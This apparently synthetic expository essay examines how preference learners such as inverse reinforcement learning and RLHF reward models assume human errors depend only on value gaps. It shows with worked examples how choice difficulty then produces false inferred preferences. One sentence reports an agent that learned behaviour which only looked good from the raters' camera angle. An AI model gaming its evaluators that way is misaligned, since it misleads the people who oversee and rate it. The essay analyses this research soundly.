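# Human Errors That Track the Difficulty of a Choice Rather Than the Value at Stake

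## How preference learners model human mistakes

A preference learner is a program that infers what people value from their choices, comparisons or actions. Engineers use such programs because it is often harder to write down what one wants than to recognise it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. It is not clear how to define a good scrambled egg in terms of the robot's sensor readings, but most people can tell which of two attempts went better. The program uses such judgments to infer a reward function, a rule that scores how good each outcome is.

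People make mistakes, and a program that assumed every choice reflected a true preference would learn the mistakes along with the preferences. Every preference learner therefore needs an assumption about how people err. The usual one is that people err more often when the options are close in value, and that nothing else about the problem affects the error rate.

### Learning from actions and from comparisons

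Inverse reinforcement learning is one way to learn people's values from what they do. It searches for a reward function that would explain their behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a lot of reward. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal. Under that assumption, if a person steering a robot across a room accidentally clips the corner of a rug, the program must discard every reward function under which touching the rug was a mistake, including the true one.

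According to *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), the field moved quickly from modeling people as perfect choosers to modeling them as noisy ones. Ramachandran and Amir proposed an early noisy model in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007). In their model, the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value, which is the total reward a person would collect by taking that action and acting perfectly from then on. Bad actions are therefore unlikely but still possible.

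A program can also learn preferences by asking people to compare options. Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or a video game and asked which clip was better. Contractors typically took three to five seconds to answer. The program gave each clip a score and adjusted the scores until they predicted the answers. It used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two clips' scores into the probability that a person picks one over the other. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

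Developers train language models on the same kind of data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) takes an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's reactions to the answers of different models. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answered Jacob Zuma, while another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The person preferred the second answer, so the program should give it the higher score.

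### The softmax rule

In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) show that one formula can be used to infer rewards from both actions and comparisons. They treat a comparison as a choice between the two clips on the screen, and a demonstration as a choice among all the paths the person could have taken. The probability of choosing an option in either case is proportional to exp(β × value). This is the softmax rule, which economists call the logit rule, game theorists call quantal response, and machine learning researchers usually call Boltzmann rationality, after a formula in statistical physics.

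The inverse temperature, β, measures how reliably a person picks the better option. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), a person chooses at random when β is zero and approaches perfect choice as β grows towards infinity.

With two options the formula simplifies. Call the value gap the amount by which the better option beats the other, by the chooser's own values. Then

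P(better option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × value gap)).

With β = 1, a value gap of 1 gives the better option 73% of choices, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%.

| Value gap | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 88% |
| 2 | 73% | 88% | 98% |
| 4 | 88% | 98% | over 99.9% |

The same percentages recur along the diagonals because only the product of β and the gap matters. A careful person facing a small gap can have the same choice probabilities as a careless person facing a large one. Choices alone therefore cannot separate β from the scale of the values, and most researchers leave β at 1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that estimating β requires a task where the reward is already known.

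The formula includes nothing else about the problem, such as the number of steps in a calculation, the quality of the picture on the screen or the time since the person last saw the options. A model with one β for every problem a person faces is a fixed-noise model, and it predicts the same error rate for any two problems with the same value gap. Christiano and colleagues added a second kind of mistake by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, since people sometimes slip even when the gap is enormous. That caps the predicted accuracy at 95%, but the 10% is the same for every pair of clips, easy or hard.

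The program learns from a choice by using the rule in reverse, inferring the person's values from what they chose. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot that can cross a rug or go around it. To use invented numbers, suppose the program considers two possibilities equally likely: the person values the detour by 1 more than the crossing, or the crossing by 1 more than the detour. With β = 1, the person would take the detour 73% of the time in the first case and 27% in the second. After seeing one detour, the program gives the first possibility a probability of 73%, and after a second detour, 88%. With β = 3, a single detour would raise it to 95%. The assumed noise determines how strongly each choice counts as evidence, so if the engineer gets it wrong, the program will misjudge the person's values.

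### What makes a choice difficult

Difficulty here means how hard it is to find out which option is better, with the value gap held fixed. This is narrower than the ordinary meaning, which includes choices between options of similar value, because the softmax rule already accounts for the size of the gap. Difficulty comes mainly from having to compute, perceive or remember which option is better.

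Phone plans show the first. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, compare three of them:

- Plan A costs $10.95 a month plus $4.45 per gigabyte of data.
- Plan B costs $11 a month plus $3.45 per gigabyte.
- Plan C costs $32 a month plus $1.60 per gigabyte.

It is easy to see that B beats A, because the monthly fees are almost equal and B's data is cheaper, but comparing C with A takes multiplication. A customer who uses 11.35 gigabytes a month would pay about $61.46 on plan A and about $50.16 on either B or C, so switching from A to either one saves about $11.30. If the customer cares only about the bill, the two value gaps are equal, and a fixed-noise model gives the same chance of error for both comparisons. But people probably make fewer mistakes comparing A with B than comparing A with C.

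A choice can also be hard because the options are difficult to see. A shopper who wants the darker of two blue jackets has an easy choice by the window and a hard one under dim lights, although neither the jackets nor the shopper's taste has changed. Raters of machine behaviour can have the same trouble. The *Survey* describes an agent that learned behaviour that looked good only from the raters' camera angle.

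Someone who liked one restaurant better than another can reliably pick it out a week after trying both, but three years later may have forgotten which was which. The South African question in PRISM also depends on memory, because a rater who does not recall the president's name has to judge the two answers on something else. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a labeler may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

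Misattribution occurs when a program treats an error caused by difficulty as evidence of what the person values. For example, if a customer gets the multiplication wrong and so stays on plan A, the program infers that the customer likes plan A.

### Holding the value gap fixed

To test whether people err more on harder problems, researchers can hold the value gap fixed, vary the difficulty, and see whether the error rate changes. If it does, people's noise depends on difficulty, and no single β can be right for both the easy and the hard version. Otherwise, a fixed-noise model loses nothing by ignoring difficulty.

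People may make more errors on problems that seem hard because those problems also have smaller value gaps, in which case the softmax rule predicts the extra errors without any role for difficulty. The cleanest way to isolate the effect of difficulty is to change only the description of the options. Chambers, Masatlioglu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Choice Difficulty*, point to experiments that present a payoff either as a single amount or as a sum of positive and negative numbers. For example, a prize of $12 can be written as $40 − $35 + $19 − $12, which adds arithmetic without changing the prize's value.

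An experimenter also needs to measure difficulty by something other than the errors themselves, or the test becomes circular. A result from Chambers and colleagues is a reason to be careful with the obvious candidate, self-reported confidence. They compare three measures: how random people's choices are, how confident people are that they chose correctly, and how much people can expect to gain given what they understand of the problem. They prove that, without further assumptions, ranking situations by any two of these measures does not determine their ranking by the third. Expected gain depends on how much people lose by each mistake, while randomness and confidence depend only on whether the choice was right. A feature that the experimenter controls, such as the number of terms in a sum, avoids this particular problem.

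The larger obstacle is that nobody can observe the value gap in ordinary choices. Suppose a customer stays on plan A. The customer may have made an arithmetic mistake, or may dislike high fixed fees or expect to use very little data next year. Each explanation fits the choice but implies a different value gap.

More data on a person's behaviour cannot by itself separate their values from their mistakes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) model a person as a reward function and a "planner" that turns the reward function into behaviour, mistakes included. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The same behaviour is therefore consistent with a person who wanted to do exactly that and succeeded, one who wanted the opposite and failed every time, and one who wanted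 nothing and acted by rote. This is true even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. They also argue that preferring simple explanations doesn't help, because these absurd explanations are among the simplest. Inferring a person's preferences therefore requires evidence or assumptions from outside the behaviour, about either their values or their mistakes.

A known-answer task fixes the value of each option, so the experimenter can tell which is correct without knowing the person's tastes. Shubatt and Yang asked participants to choose phone plans for a hypothetical consumer whose data use was stated, and paid bonuses based on the money saved, so choosing the more expensive plan was an error. Because they knew the exact difference in cost for every pair of plans, they could account for its effect, and they found that the tradeoffs between fees still predicted errors.

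Picking the cheapest plan for a stranger may not be much like having preferences, but *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) argues that if the softmax rule cannot explain what people do when the reward is known, nobody can use it to infer the correct reward from behaviour alone. That is slightly too strong, because a program with the wrong noise model can still rank two options correctly if people choose the better one more often than not. Still, anyone who thinks difficulty stops mattering once real tastes are involved needs to explain why, since multiplication is no easier when the bill is one's own, although people may try harder at it.

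### Why the rule is popular anyway

Researchers have long known that the softmax rule is too simple, but they still use it, partly because it was a real improvement on the assumption of perfect choice. Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on randomly generated decision problems with between 10 and 1,000 states, using two kinds of imperfect simulated agent: one that had stopped learning before it reached the best behaviour, and one that looked only a limited number of steps ahead. For both, their method recovered the true rewards more accurately than Ng and Russell's algorithm did. The second agent's mistakes came from limited planning rather than random slips, but this was an easy test because the agent's planning horizon was only slightly too short.

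The rule is also convenient. It has one parameter, which most people leave at 1. It gives exact formulas for the probabilities and for their gradients, which a program needs to adjust its estimates. Liu and colleagues show that if the score is a weighted sum of features of an answer, fitting the weights to comparisons is logistic regression, which any statistics package provides. Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, criticise such models at length but concede that the main reason for using simple models of people is that they make learning more tractable. The rule also has theoretical derivations, but convenience probably explains more of its success.

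The rule correctly predicts that people choose less reliably when the options are nearly equal in value. For this reason, Shubatt and Yang keep the value gap in their own model, which adds a term for difficulty. They note that studies of response times document the effect well. A preference learner would do worse by ignoring how close the options are in value than by ignoring everything else that affects mistakes.

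The softmax rule has remained the default. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that most algorithms for learning from actions assume either optimal behaviour, the softmax rule or a close variant of it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls the Bradley-Terry objective the most common way to train a reward model. Another recent textbook, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), lists the assumptions behind that objective, including that the probability of a preference depends only on the difference in rewards, and says they often fail in practice. It mentions extensions to rankings of several options and to rewards with more than one dimension, but neither lets the noise depend on the difficulty of the choice.

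## Why the softmax rule has no term for difficulty

Researchers have derived the softmax rule from errors in judging value, from an observer's ignorance and from the effort of acquiring information. In each derivation, difficulty drops out because of an assumption that may be false. None of them shows that difficulty cannot matter, so they don't justify the fixed-noise model beyond its convenience.

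### Random errors in judging value

In the random utility derivation, a person judges the value of each option with some error and picks the option that seems best. The errors come from a Gumbel distribution, which is a lopsided bell curve. If option A is better than option B, the person picks A unless the error in judging B exceeds the error in judging A by more than the value gap. The difference between two independent Gumbel errors of the same size follows a logistic distribution, which gives the softmax rule for two options. Here β is the inverse of the size of the errors.

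Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, note that among random utility models only Gumbel errors produce the softmax rule, and that nobody has given a clear economic or psychological reason to expect errors of that shape. The rule has no term for difficulty because the errors have the same size in every problem, whether the person is comparing two round numbers or two long sums. Their shape is not the reason, since normally distributed errors would give nearly the same probabilities.

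The assumption that the errors are independent also leaves out some of the difficulty. If the customer choosing between phone plans A, B and C will use 11.35 gigabytes a month but underestimates this by 5 gigabytes, the estimated bill falls by $22.25 on plan A, $17.25 on plan B and $8.00 on plan C. Plan B still looks cheaper than A ($32.91 against $39.21), but plan C now looks more expensive than both ($42.16). The one mistake affects all three estimates, and most of it cancels when the customer compares A with B. Independent errors never cancel in this way. A modeler can allow errors that are correlated or grow with the problem, but the result is no longer a softmax rule with one β.

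A related derivation, which the psychologist Duncan Luce published in 1959, starts from the axiom that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available. It follows that every option has a score and that the odds between any two options depend only on their scores. The rule therefore cannot represent difficulty that is specific to a pair of options. Suppose plans B and C cost the same, and customers offered those two choose each half the time. If they choose B over A nine times in ten, then they must also choose C over A nine times in ten, however much multiplication that comparison takes.

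### The least committed guess

The maximum entropy derivation is about someone observing the choices. Entropy, −Σ p log p, measures how evenly a probability distribution spreads over the options. The physicist Edwin Jaynes used entropy maximization to reinterpret statistical mechanics in 1957, and Ziebart and colleagues applied it to inverse reinforcement learning in 2008.

Suppose the observer knows that a person keeps choosing among options worth 0, 1 and 2, and earns 1.575 on average. Many patterns of choice fit. The person might never choose the middle option and pick the best one 79% of the time, or never choose the worst option and pick the best one 57.5% of the time. An observer who wants to assume nothing beyond the average takes the distribution with the highest entropy that matches it. To find it, set the derivative of the entropy, with one multiplier for each constraint, to zero:

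−log p(x) − 1 + β × value(x) − μ = 0.

The multiplier β enforces the average, and μ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for p(x) gives probabilities proportional to exp(β × value). In the example, β is 1, and the person chooses the three options 9.0%, 24.5% and 66.5% of the time.

The softmax rule has no term for difficulty because the observer knows only the average value. Guessing from that average may be sensible with a stranger, but it isn't evidence about how people err. If the observer learned that the person averages 1.575 on easy problems and 1.2 on hard ones, the same method would give a β of 1 for the easy problems and about 0.3 for the hard ones.

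### A price on information

The third derivation comes closest to a theory of difficulty, because it starts from the premise that thinking takes time and effort. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) gives the example of an antelope that meets a predator and would be eaten before it could consider every escape route.

In their model a person starts with a default policy p0, the probabilities with which they would choose if they did not think at all. Thinking moves them to a new policy p. The cost is proportional to the divergence of p from p0, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. The person maximizes expected value minus this cost:

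Σ p(x) × value(x) − (1/β) × Σ p(x) log(p(x)/p0(x)).

The solution takes three steps.

1. Add a multiplier μ to make the probabilities sum to one, and set the derivative with respect to p(x) to zero: value(x) − (1/β) × [log(p(x)/p0(x)) + 1] − μ = 0.
2. Rearrange: log(p(x)/p0(x)) = β × value(x) − (1 + βμ).
3. Take exponentials. The last term is the same for every option, so it only rescales the probabilities, and p(x) is proportional to p0(x) × exp(β × value(x)).

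If the default gives every option the same probability, p0 cancels and the softmax rule remains. For example, suppose one option is worth 1 more than the other, β = 1, and the default is 50% each. Choosing the better option 73% of the time raises the expected value by 0.23, with a penalty of 0.11 for departing from the default. At 88%, the gain would be 0.38 but the penalty would be 0.33, so the person stops at 73%.

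The information-processing cost behind the softmax rule depends only on how far the choice probabilities move. The cost of moving from 50% to 73% is 0.11, whether the person needed a glance or a page of arithmetic to find the better option. Ortega and Braun leave to future work how this cost relates to the time and memory that algorithms need.

They also interpret β more concretely as the number of options a person examines. In this version, a person draws numbered balls from an urn, putting each one back, and keeps the highest number seen. The best number is more likely to turn up with more draws, and the resulting probabilities approach a softmax form in which β is the number of draws. The person never has to solve an optimization problem, which avoids the paradox that weighing the effort of thinking would itself take more thinking. But because the value of each ball is plain on sight,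 the model includes the effort of looking through many options without the effort of working out what any one of them is worth.

Matějka and McKay model a person who is unsure what the options are worth and can investigate anything about them, as precisely as they like, before choosing. Investigating lowers the person's payoff by 1/β for each unit by which it is expected to reduce the Shannon entropy of their beliefs. Under the best strategy, the probability of choosing an option is again proportional to p0 × exp(β × value), where p0 is how often the person picks that option on average across all the situations they might be in. If the options look alike beforehand, this is the ordinary softmax rule, whatever else the person believes about the values.

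Although the person now has to find out which option is better, difficulty still doesn't appear in the rule, because the entropy cost of an answer doesn't depend on how hard it is to work out. Matějka and McKay motivate this cost as a charge per yes-or-no question, and the person can choose the questions. One could be "Is plan C cheaper than plan A?" If yes and no seem equally likely, the answer has the same entropy cost as the answer to "Is plan B cheaper than plan A?", and any multiplication needed to work it out adds nothing.

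### Why similar situations cost no more to tell apart

The Shannon cost also does not depend on how much two situations resemble each other. Suppose a screen shows 100 red and blue dots, of which 20, 40, 60 or 80 are red, each equally likely. A person says which color is more common and earns 2 for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. With β = 1, the model predicts 88% correct answers in all four cases. Most people would surely do better with 80 red dots than with 60.

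The model rules this out because the person would have to acquire information they cannot use. For the person to do better at 80 than at 60, their answers must depend on which of the two screens they saw, although the correct answer to both is "red". Getting 95% right on the lopsided screens and 81% on the closer ones gives the same average accuracy as 88% on all of them, but it requires 0.35 units of information instead of 0.33. Equal accuracy on easy and hard screens therefore has a lower Shannon cost.

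This holds beyond the example. *Neighborhood-Based Information Costs* (Hébert and Woodford, 2021) proves that under the Shannon cost, a person must behave identically in any two situations if each action has the same payoff in both. An earlier version of the paper describes a buyer who is unsure what some assets are worth. If all values are equally likely, the Shannon cost of telling apart two nearly equal values is the same as for two very different ones.

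*Modeling information acquisition* (2025) calls it a well-known limitation that situations matter only through their prior probabilities and payoffs, though it considers this natural in some applications. Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018), in *The Cost of Information*, suggest one reason for the mismatch. The economist Christopher Sims, who introduced the Shannon cost into economics, wanted to model the effort of processing information, as when someone reads a newspaper. Producing information, as the newspaper's reporters do, is a different activity and may have different costs. Someone squinting at a screen of dots is arguably both producing and processing information.

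### Charging more for neighboring situations

Hébert and Woodford replace the Shannon cost with one that depends on how similar the possible situations are. The modeler groups these situations into neighborhoods, sets of situations that are hard to tell apart. Responding differently to situations in the same neighborhood adds to this cost. If two situations share no neighborhood, responding differently to them adds no cost directly, but may still add some through the distinctions that lie between them.

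On the dot screens, let each neighborhood be a pair of adjacent screens: 20 and 40, 40 and 60, 60 and 80. Make all three pairs equally hard to tell apart, and set the price so that average accuracy stays at 88%. The two costs then predict these probabilities of answering "red":

| Red dots out of 100 | Shannon cost | Neighborhood-based cost |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12% | 5% |
| 40 | 12% | 19% |
| 60 | 88% | 81% |
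| 80 | 88% | 95% |

Under the Shannon cost, the answers jump from 12% to 88% between 40 and 60 red dots and stay constant on either side. The neighborhood-based cost of such a jump is high, so the person spreads the change over all four screens. The reward for a correct answer is 2 on every screen, so the value gap is fixed and the difference between 81% and 95% comes entirely from difficulty.

With more and more screens in between, the cost approaches an average of

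(slope of p)² / (p × (1 − p)),

where p is the probability of answering "red" and the slope is how fast it changes as red dots replace blue ones. Statisticians call this quantity Fisher information. A sudden jump has an infinite slope, so no one would pay for it. Hébert and Woodford show that in a wide class of two-option problems the best affordable response is an S-shaped curve, flat at both ends and steeper in the middle, like the curves that psychologists measure in perceptual experiments. Zhang (2025), in *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves*, adds that raising the stakes makes the curve steeper near the threshold and brings it closer to 0% and 100% at the ends. People who stand to gain more look harder, but the close cases remain harder than the clear ones.

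The choice of information cost also matters when people have to anticipate each other. In a model of a currency crisis, the currency collapses if enough traders bet against it, and each trader wants to bet only if the others will. Under the Shannon cost, traders can all switch sharply at the same level of the central bank's reserves. Many levels could be this threshold, so the model does not determine when the crisis comes. Under the Fisher information cost, traders cannot switch so sharply, and Hébert and Woodford find that, under mild conditions, only one threshold is possible.

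Similarity may matter for symbols as well as for pictures. Hébert and Woodford cite a classic experiment in which people had to say quickly whether a two-digit number was larger or smaller than a reference number such as 65. They were slower and made more mistakes when the two numbers were close, and a shared first digit did not fully explain this.

Pomatto and colleagues reach a similar result from different assumptions. They assume that the cost of two independent pieces of evidence is the sum of their separate costs, and that a test with a 50% chance of producing any evidence costs half as much as one that always does. The resulting cost function has a separate coefficient for every pair of situations. When the situations are points on a line, two further assumptions make each coefficient proportional to 1/distance², so halving the distance between two situations quadruples their coefficient.

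These costs fit perception better than calculation. The modeler has to decide which situations are neighbors, and the order is obvious for dots or weights but not for phone plans. Plans B and C save the customer the same amount compared with plan A, so if the modeler orders situations by the difference between the two bills, both comparisons are equally far from a tie and the model predicts equal errors. To predict more errors for plan C, the modeler would have to build the structure of the fees into the neighborhoods, which already requires a theory of what makes arithmetic hard.

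### β as the price of thinking

Defenders of the softmax rule can accept much of this. If 1/β is the price of information, it need not be the same everywhere. Ortega and Braun compare setting a molecule, a coin, a door and a train to one of two positions. Each takes the same amount of information, but the train takes far more work. They also let β differ between steps in a sequence of decisions, as later models of planning do. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) lets the price vary with features of the problem, and observes that clearly organized information may take very little effort to use.

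A constant β is an extra assumption even within the theory of information costs. Matějka and McKay note that their formula still holds if the total cost is not proportional to the amount of information, as long as 1/β is the cost of the last unit the person acquires. The formula also holds if the person has a fixed capacity for information. In either case, β can change from one problem to the next.

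Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, interpret β as the energy that an initially indifferent person can use to find out which actions bring high rewards. They regard this interpretation as some theoretical justification for the softmax rule, but they also argue that people plan with familiar routines, which the standard model mistakes for preferences. For example, someone who crosses the city by taxi may never have thought of borrowing a friend's bicycle, so a program should not conclude that they enjoy sitting in taxis.

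The softmax rule can account for much of the effect of difficulty if β varies between choices. In the dot example, it reproduces the neighborhood-based predictions exactly if β is 1.47 for the screens with 20 and 80 red dots and 0.73 for those with 40 and 60. With only two options, some positive β fits any case in which people choose the better option more than half the time.

Adjusting β cannot account for every effect of difficulty. Suppose many customers choosing between plans A and C see C's $32 monthly fee and wrongly conclude that C costs more. If most of them choose A, only a negative β fits, which would mean that they prefer higher bills. Or suppose customers choose among all three plans. B and C cost the same, so the softmax rule gives them equal shares for every β, even if people choose B more often because its advantage over A is easier to see. A default policy that favored B could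 produce the difference, but then the modeler would need a reason for the default.

Letting β vary from problem to problem would also make preferences harder to learn, because choices reveal only the product of β and the value gap. A program could then explain any error rate by adjusting β, without learning how much the person cares. To learn anything about the gap, it would need independent information about β, such as a measured feature of the problem that predicts how hard it is.

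## How fixed noise turns difficulty into a false preference

A preference learner that uses the same noise parameter, β, for every comparison treats the share of people who choose an option as a measure of its value. If some comparisons are harder than others, that share also depends on difficulty, so the learner can rank an option highly just because people found it easy to judge.

### A reversed ranking

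Suppose many customers with the same tastes are on an old phone plan, and the company offers some of them plan X and others plan Y. Switching to X is worth 1 to each customer, and switching to Y is worth 1.5. Plan X is the old plan at a lower price, so customers can see at once that it is better. Plan Y has a higher monthly fee and cheaper data, so judging it takes multiplication. Suppose also that both decisions follow the softmax rule, with β = 3 for X and β = 0.5 for Y. Then 95% of customers accept X (1/(1 + exp(−3 × 1)) = 0.95), and 68% accept Y (1/(1 + exp(−0.5 × 1.5)) = 0.68).

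The program sees only these acceptance rates. It solves the softmax rule for the value gap:

inferred gap = (1/β) × log(share who accept / share who refuse).

The log odds are 3 for X and 0.75 for Y, so a program that assumes β = 1 ranks the plans in the wrong order.

| | Plan X | Plan Y |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share who accept | 95% | 68% |
| Inferred value if β = 0.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
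| Inferred value if β = 1 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Inferred value if β = 3 | 1 | 0.25 |

No single β repairs the ranking, because the program divides both log odds by the same β. It infers X's value correctly with β = 3 and Y's with β = 0.5, but with any β it rates X four times as valuable as Y. In general, the ranking reverses whenever the ratio of the two true βs is larger than the ratio of the true values, which here is 1.5. When two options are closer in value, a smaller difference in difficulty is enough to reverse their ranking.

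More data makes the program more confident in the wrong ranking. If 95 of 100 customers accept X and 68 of 100 accept Y, a program with β = 1 can give 95% ranges of 2.0 to 3.8 for the value of X and 0.3 to 1.2 for Y. With 10,000 customers for each plan at the same acceptance rates, the ranges shrink to about 2.9 to 3.1 and 0.71 to 0.79, and neither contains the true value.

People also produce reversals of this kind with lotteries. Shubatt and Yang discuss a pair of lotteries, one offering a 19% chance of $23.50 and the other a 94% chance of $4.75. Most people choose the second when offered both, yet they put a higher price on the first. Shubatt and Yang argue that the first lottery is harder to compare with a sure sum of money, and that people who are unsure of a price give one nearer the middle of the available range. Here difficulty raises the apparent value of the harder option instead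 of lowering it. A program that learned from prices would rank the lotteries in the opposite order from one that learned from direct choices.

### Extra noise and systematic error

In the phone plan example, difficulty makes customers less reliable, but most still accept Y, so the program correctly infers that Y is better than the old plan and is wrong only about how much better. When difficulty pushes accuracy below 50%, the program also gets the direction of the preference wrong. If the high monthly fee puts off so many customers that only 40% accept Y, the log odds of acceptance are −0.41, and for any positive β the program infers that customers prefer the old plan, even though Y would make them better off.

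*Cognitive Noise and Altruistic Preferences* (Witzig, 2024) reports an experiment in which 300 participants repeatedly chose between taking money and giving a possibly different amount to someone else. For one group, Witzig replaced each amount with a sum that participants had to work out. This group responded less to changes in the amounts, as one would expect from extra noise, and it also gave money away significantly more often. A fixed-noise learner would infer that this group was more generous, when only the difficulty of the choices had changed.

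Witzig then showed participants the same figures and asked only which number was larger. Generosity has no bearing on that question, but the sums again made participants less sensitive to the numbers and less likely to pick the one that had been their own payment. Witzig concludes that the likely cause is how people perceive numbers they are unsure of. The choices about giving could not have settled this alone, because a statistical model that Witzig fitted to them left several explanations open, including uncertainty about one's own generosity.

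### The short-sighted agent

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) measured the damage from wrong assumptions by simulating people whose values and biases they had chosen. One simulated person plans a fixed number of steps ahead and ignores everything beyond. Its errors depend on how far ahead it would have to look, which is a form of difficulty.

In their example, this agent crosses a small grid of ice with holes and two rewards, one near and one far. An agent that plans four steps ahead or fewer never considers the far reward, so it walks to the near one. Someone who planned fully and followed the softmax rule would do that only if the near reward was not much smaller than the far one, so that is what the program infers.

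Reducing the grid to a choice between two routes, with a near reward of 1 and a far reward of 4, and ignoring delays and accidents shows how quickly this goes wrong. At β = 10, the level assumed in Chan and colleagues' program, the probability that someone with these values would take the near route is 1/(1 + exp(30)), or about one in ten trillion. After a single trip by that route, the program has all but ruled out the person's true values. Lowering β to 1 raises the probability to 4.7%, but this only delays the false conclusion, because ten such trips rule out the true values as firmly.

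Chan and colleagues tested the program on many randomly generated problems and scored it by the probability it gave to the true reward function. When it treated a biased agent as a softmax chooser, it could score worse than if it had ignored the agent's behaviour and kept its initial guess. It did much better with an approximately correct model of the agent. For instance, when the agent looked only a fixed number of steps ahead, a program that assumed the agent cared less and less about later rewards still scored higher than one that assumed softmax choice.

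They also found that mistakes can reveal values. In a driving simulation, a car that planned seven steps ahead drove in much the same way under all four reward functions they tried, so its behaviour gave almost no evidence of which one it had. A car that planned three steps ahead left the road to overtake when its reward function put enough weight on speed, and merged into traffic otherwise. A program given the car's short planning horizon could use this difference to narrow the four reward functions to about two.

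A year later, *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* tested the simpler remedy of keeping the softmax rule but measuring β. The researchers gave simulated people four known reward functions, asked for feedback five times on each, and then used the best-fitting β to learn unknown rewards. The fitted β led to better decisions than β = 1 when the simulated people were short-sighted or cared mostly about the most intense moment of an experience, but it made no difference when they were too optimistic about their chances. Even where fitting β helped, the program often did far worse than one with an exact model of the bias.

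The same paper recommends guessing low when β is uncertain. If the person makes a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises, so a program that assumes a high β becomes confident in the wrong answer, while one that assumes a low β learns slowly. In a study, seven real users steered through a grid with slippery controls and compared pairs of routes. Fitting β helped with the steering but mattered less for the comparisons, which the users got nearly all right.

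Fitting a separate β to each kind of feedback accounts for steering being harder than comparing, but not for some comparisons being harder than others. Suppose the phone company measures β using tasks with known answers, where the value gap is always 1. Half of the tasks are as easy as judging X, and the other half are as hard as judging Y. Customers get 79% right on average, so the fitted β is 1.31. The program then values X at 2.3 and Y at 0.57, so it still ranks them in the wrong order.

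These two papers showed that the wrong error model can do serious harm, but mostly with simulated people and invented biases. Later experiments with real people, such as Witzig's and Shubatt and Yang's, vary or measure the difficulty of individual problems, which a program would need to tell X from Y.

### Why a flexible β is not enough

Giving every comparison its own β would not fix this by itself, because we can infer only the product of β and the value gap from the choices. Log odds of 3 for plan X could come from a gap of 1 with β = 3, a gap of 3 with β = 1, or a gap of 0.1 with β = 30.

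Comparing more pairs doesn't help, because each pair adds its own unknown β. Ten options make 45 pairs. A fixed-noise model has to fit 45 log odds with nine value gaps, so the data can prove it wrong. A model with a free β for each pair has 54 unknowns, so it can fit almost any pattern of choices, and the fit doesn't show how much people care about anything. As long as every β is positive, the program can still learn which option in a pair is better, but it cannot compare X with Y unless a chain of majority choices connects them.

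*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) sets out what an observer can learn from choices under different assumptions about noise. With no assumptions, the choices reveal no preferences. Suppose someone chooses between a sure payment of 1 and a 5% chance of 20, and their taste for risk varies from day to day. They might choose the gamble only 40% of the time but value it more on average, because they like it a lot on the days they choose it.

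If the noise is symmetric, favouring each option equally often and by equal amounts, the option people choose more than half the time is the better one. But symmetry is not enough to rank two options by comparing each with a third, such as ranking X and Y by comparing each with the old plan. The standard way to do that from choices alone is to assume that the noise has the same shape and size in every pair, as a fixed-noise model does.

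Assuming fixed noise can change which theory of preferences the data favour. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite work by Buschena and Zilberman on choices between lotteries. When Buschena and Zilberman assumed equal noise in every problem, their data favoured alternatives to expected utility, the standard theory of choice under risk, but no alternative improved on expected utility once they let the noise vary.

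Armstrong and Mindermann go further by allowing errors of any kind. They prove that any behaviour fits any reward function by letting the planner ignore the reward function and always produce the observed behaviour. They also construct an explanation in which the person has the opposite values. For any reward function, its planner does what the person's true planner would do for the negative of that function. When this new planner is given the negative of the true rewards, the two minus signs cancel and the behaviour is the same. Describing this second explanation takes only a few extra symbols, so we cannot tell whether people want something or its opposite by preferring the simpler explanation.

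The argument depends on two assumptions. Any function from rewards to behaviour counts as a possible planner, however absurd. Simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that describes the explanation, in a language where operations such as changing a sign are short. (Someone could rig a language so that the true explanation was the shortest.)

The claim that the true explanation is more complex than the absurd ones is a conjecture supported by examples. One is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a social security number, affects what people will pay. The effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a true account of human error would have to include such details.

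Even so, fairly weak assumptions about errors can help a lot. For example, assuming that people choose the better of two options more often than not is enough to rule out a planner that always pursues the opposite of what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people constantly judge each other's mistakes and often agree, so they must share some such assumptions.

### Evidence that can separate value from difficulty

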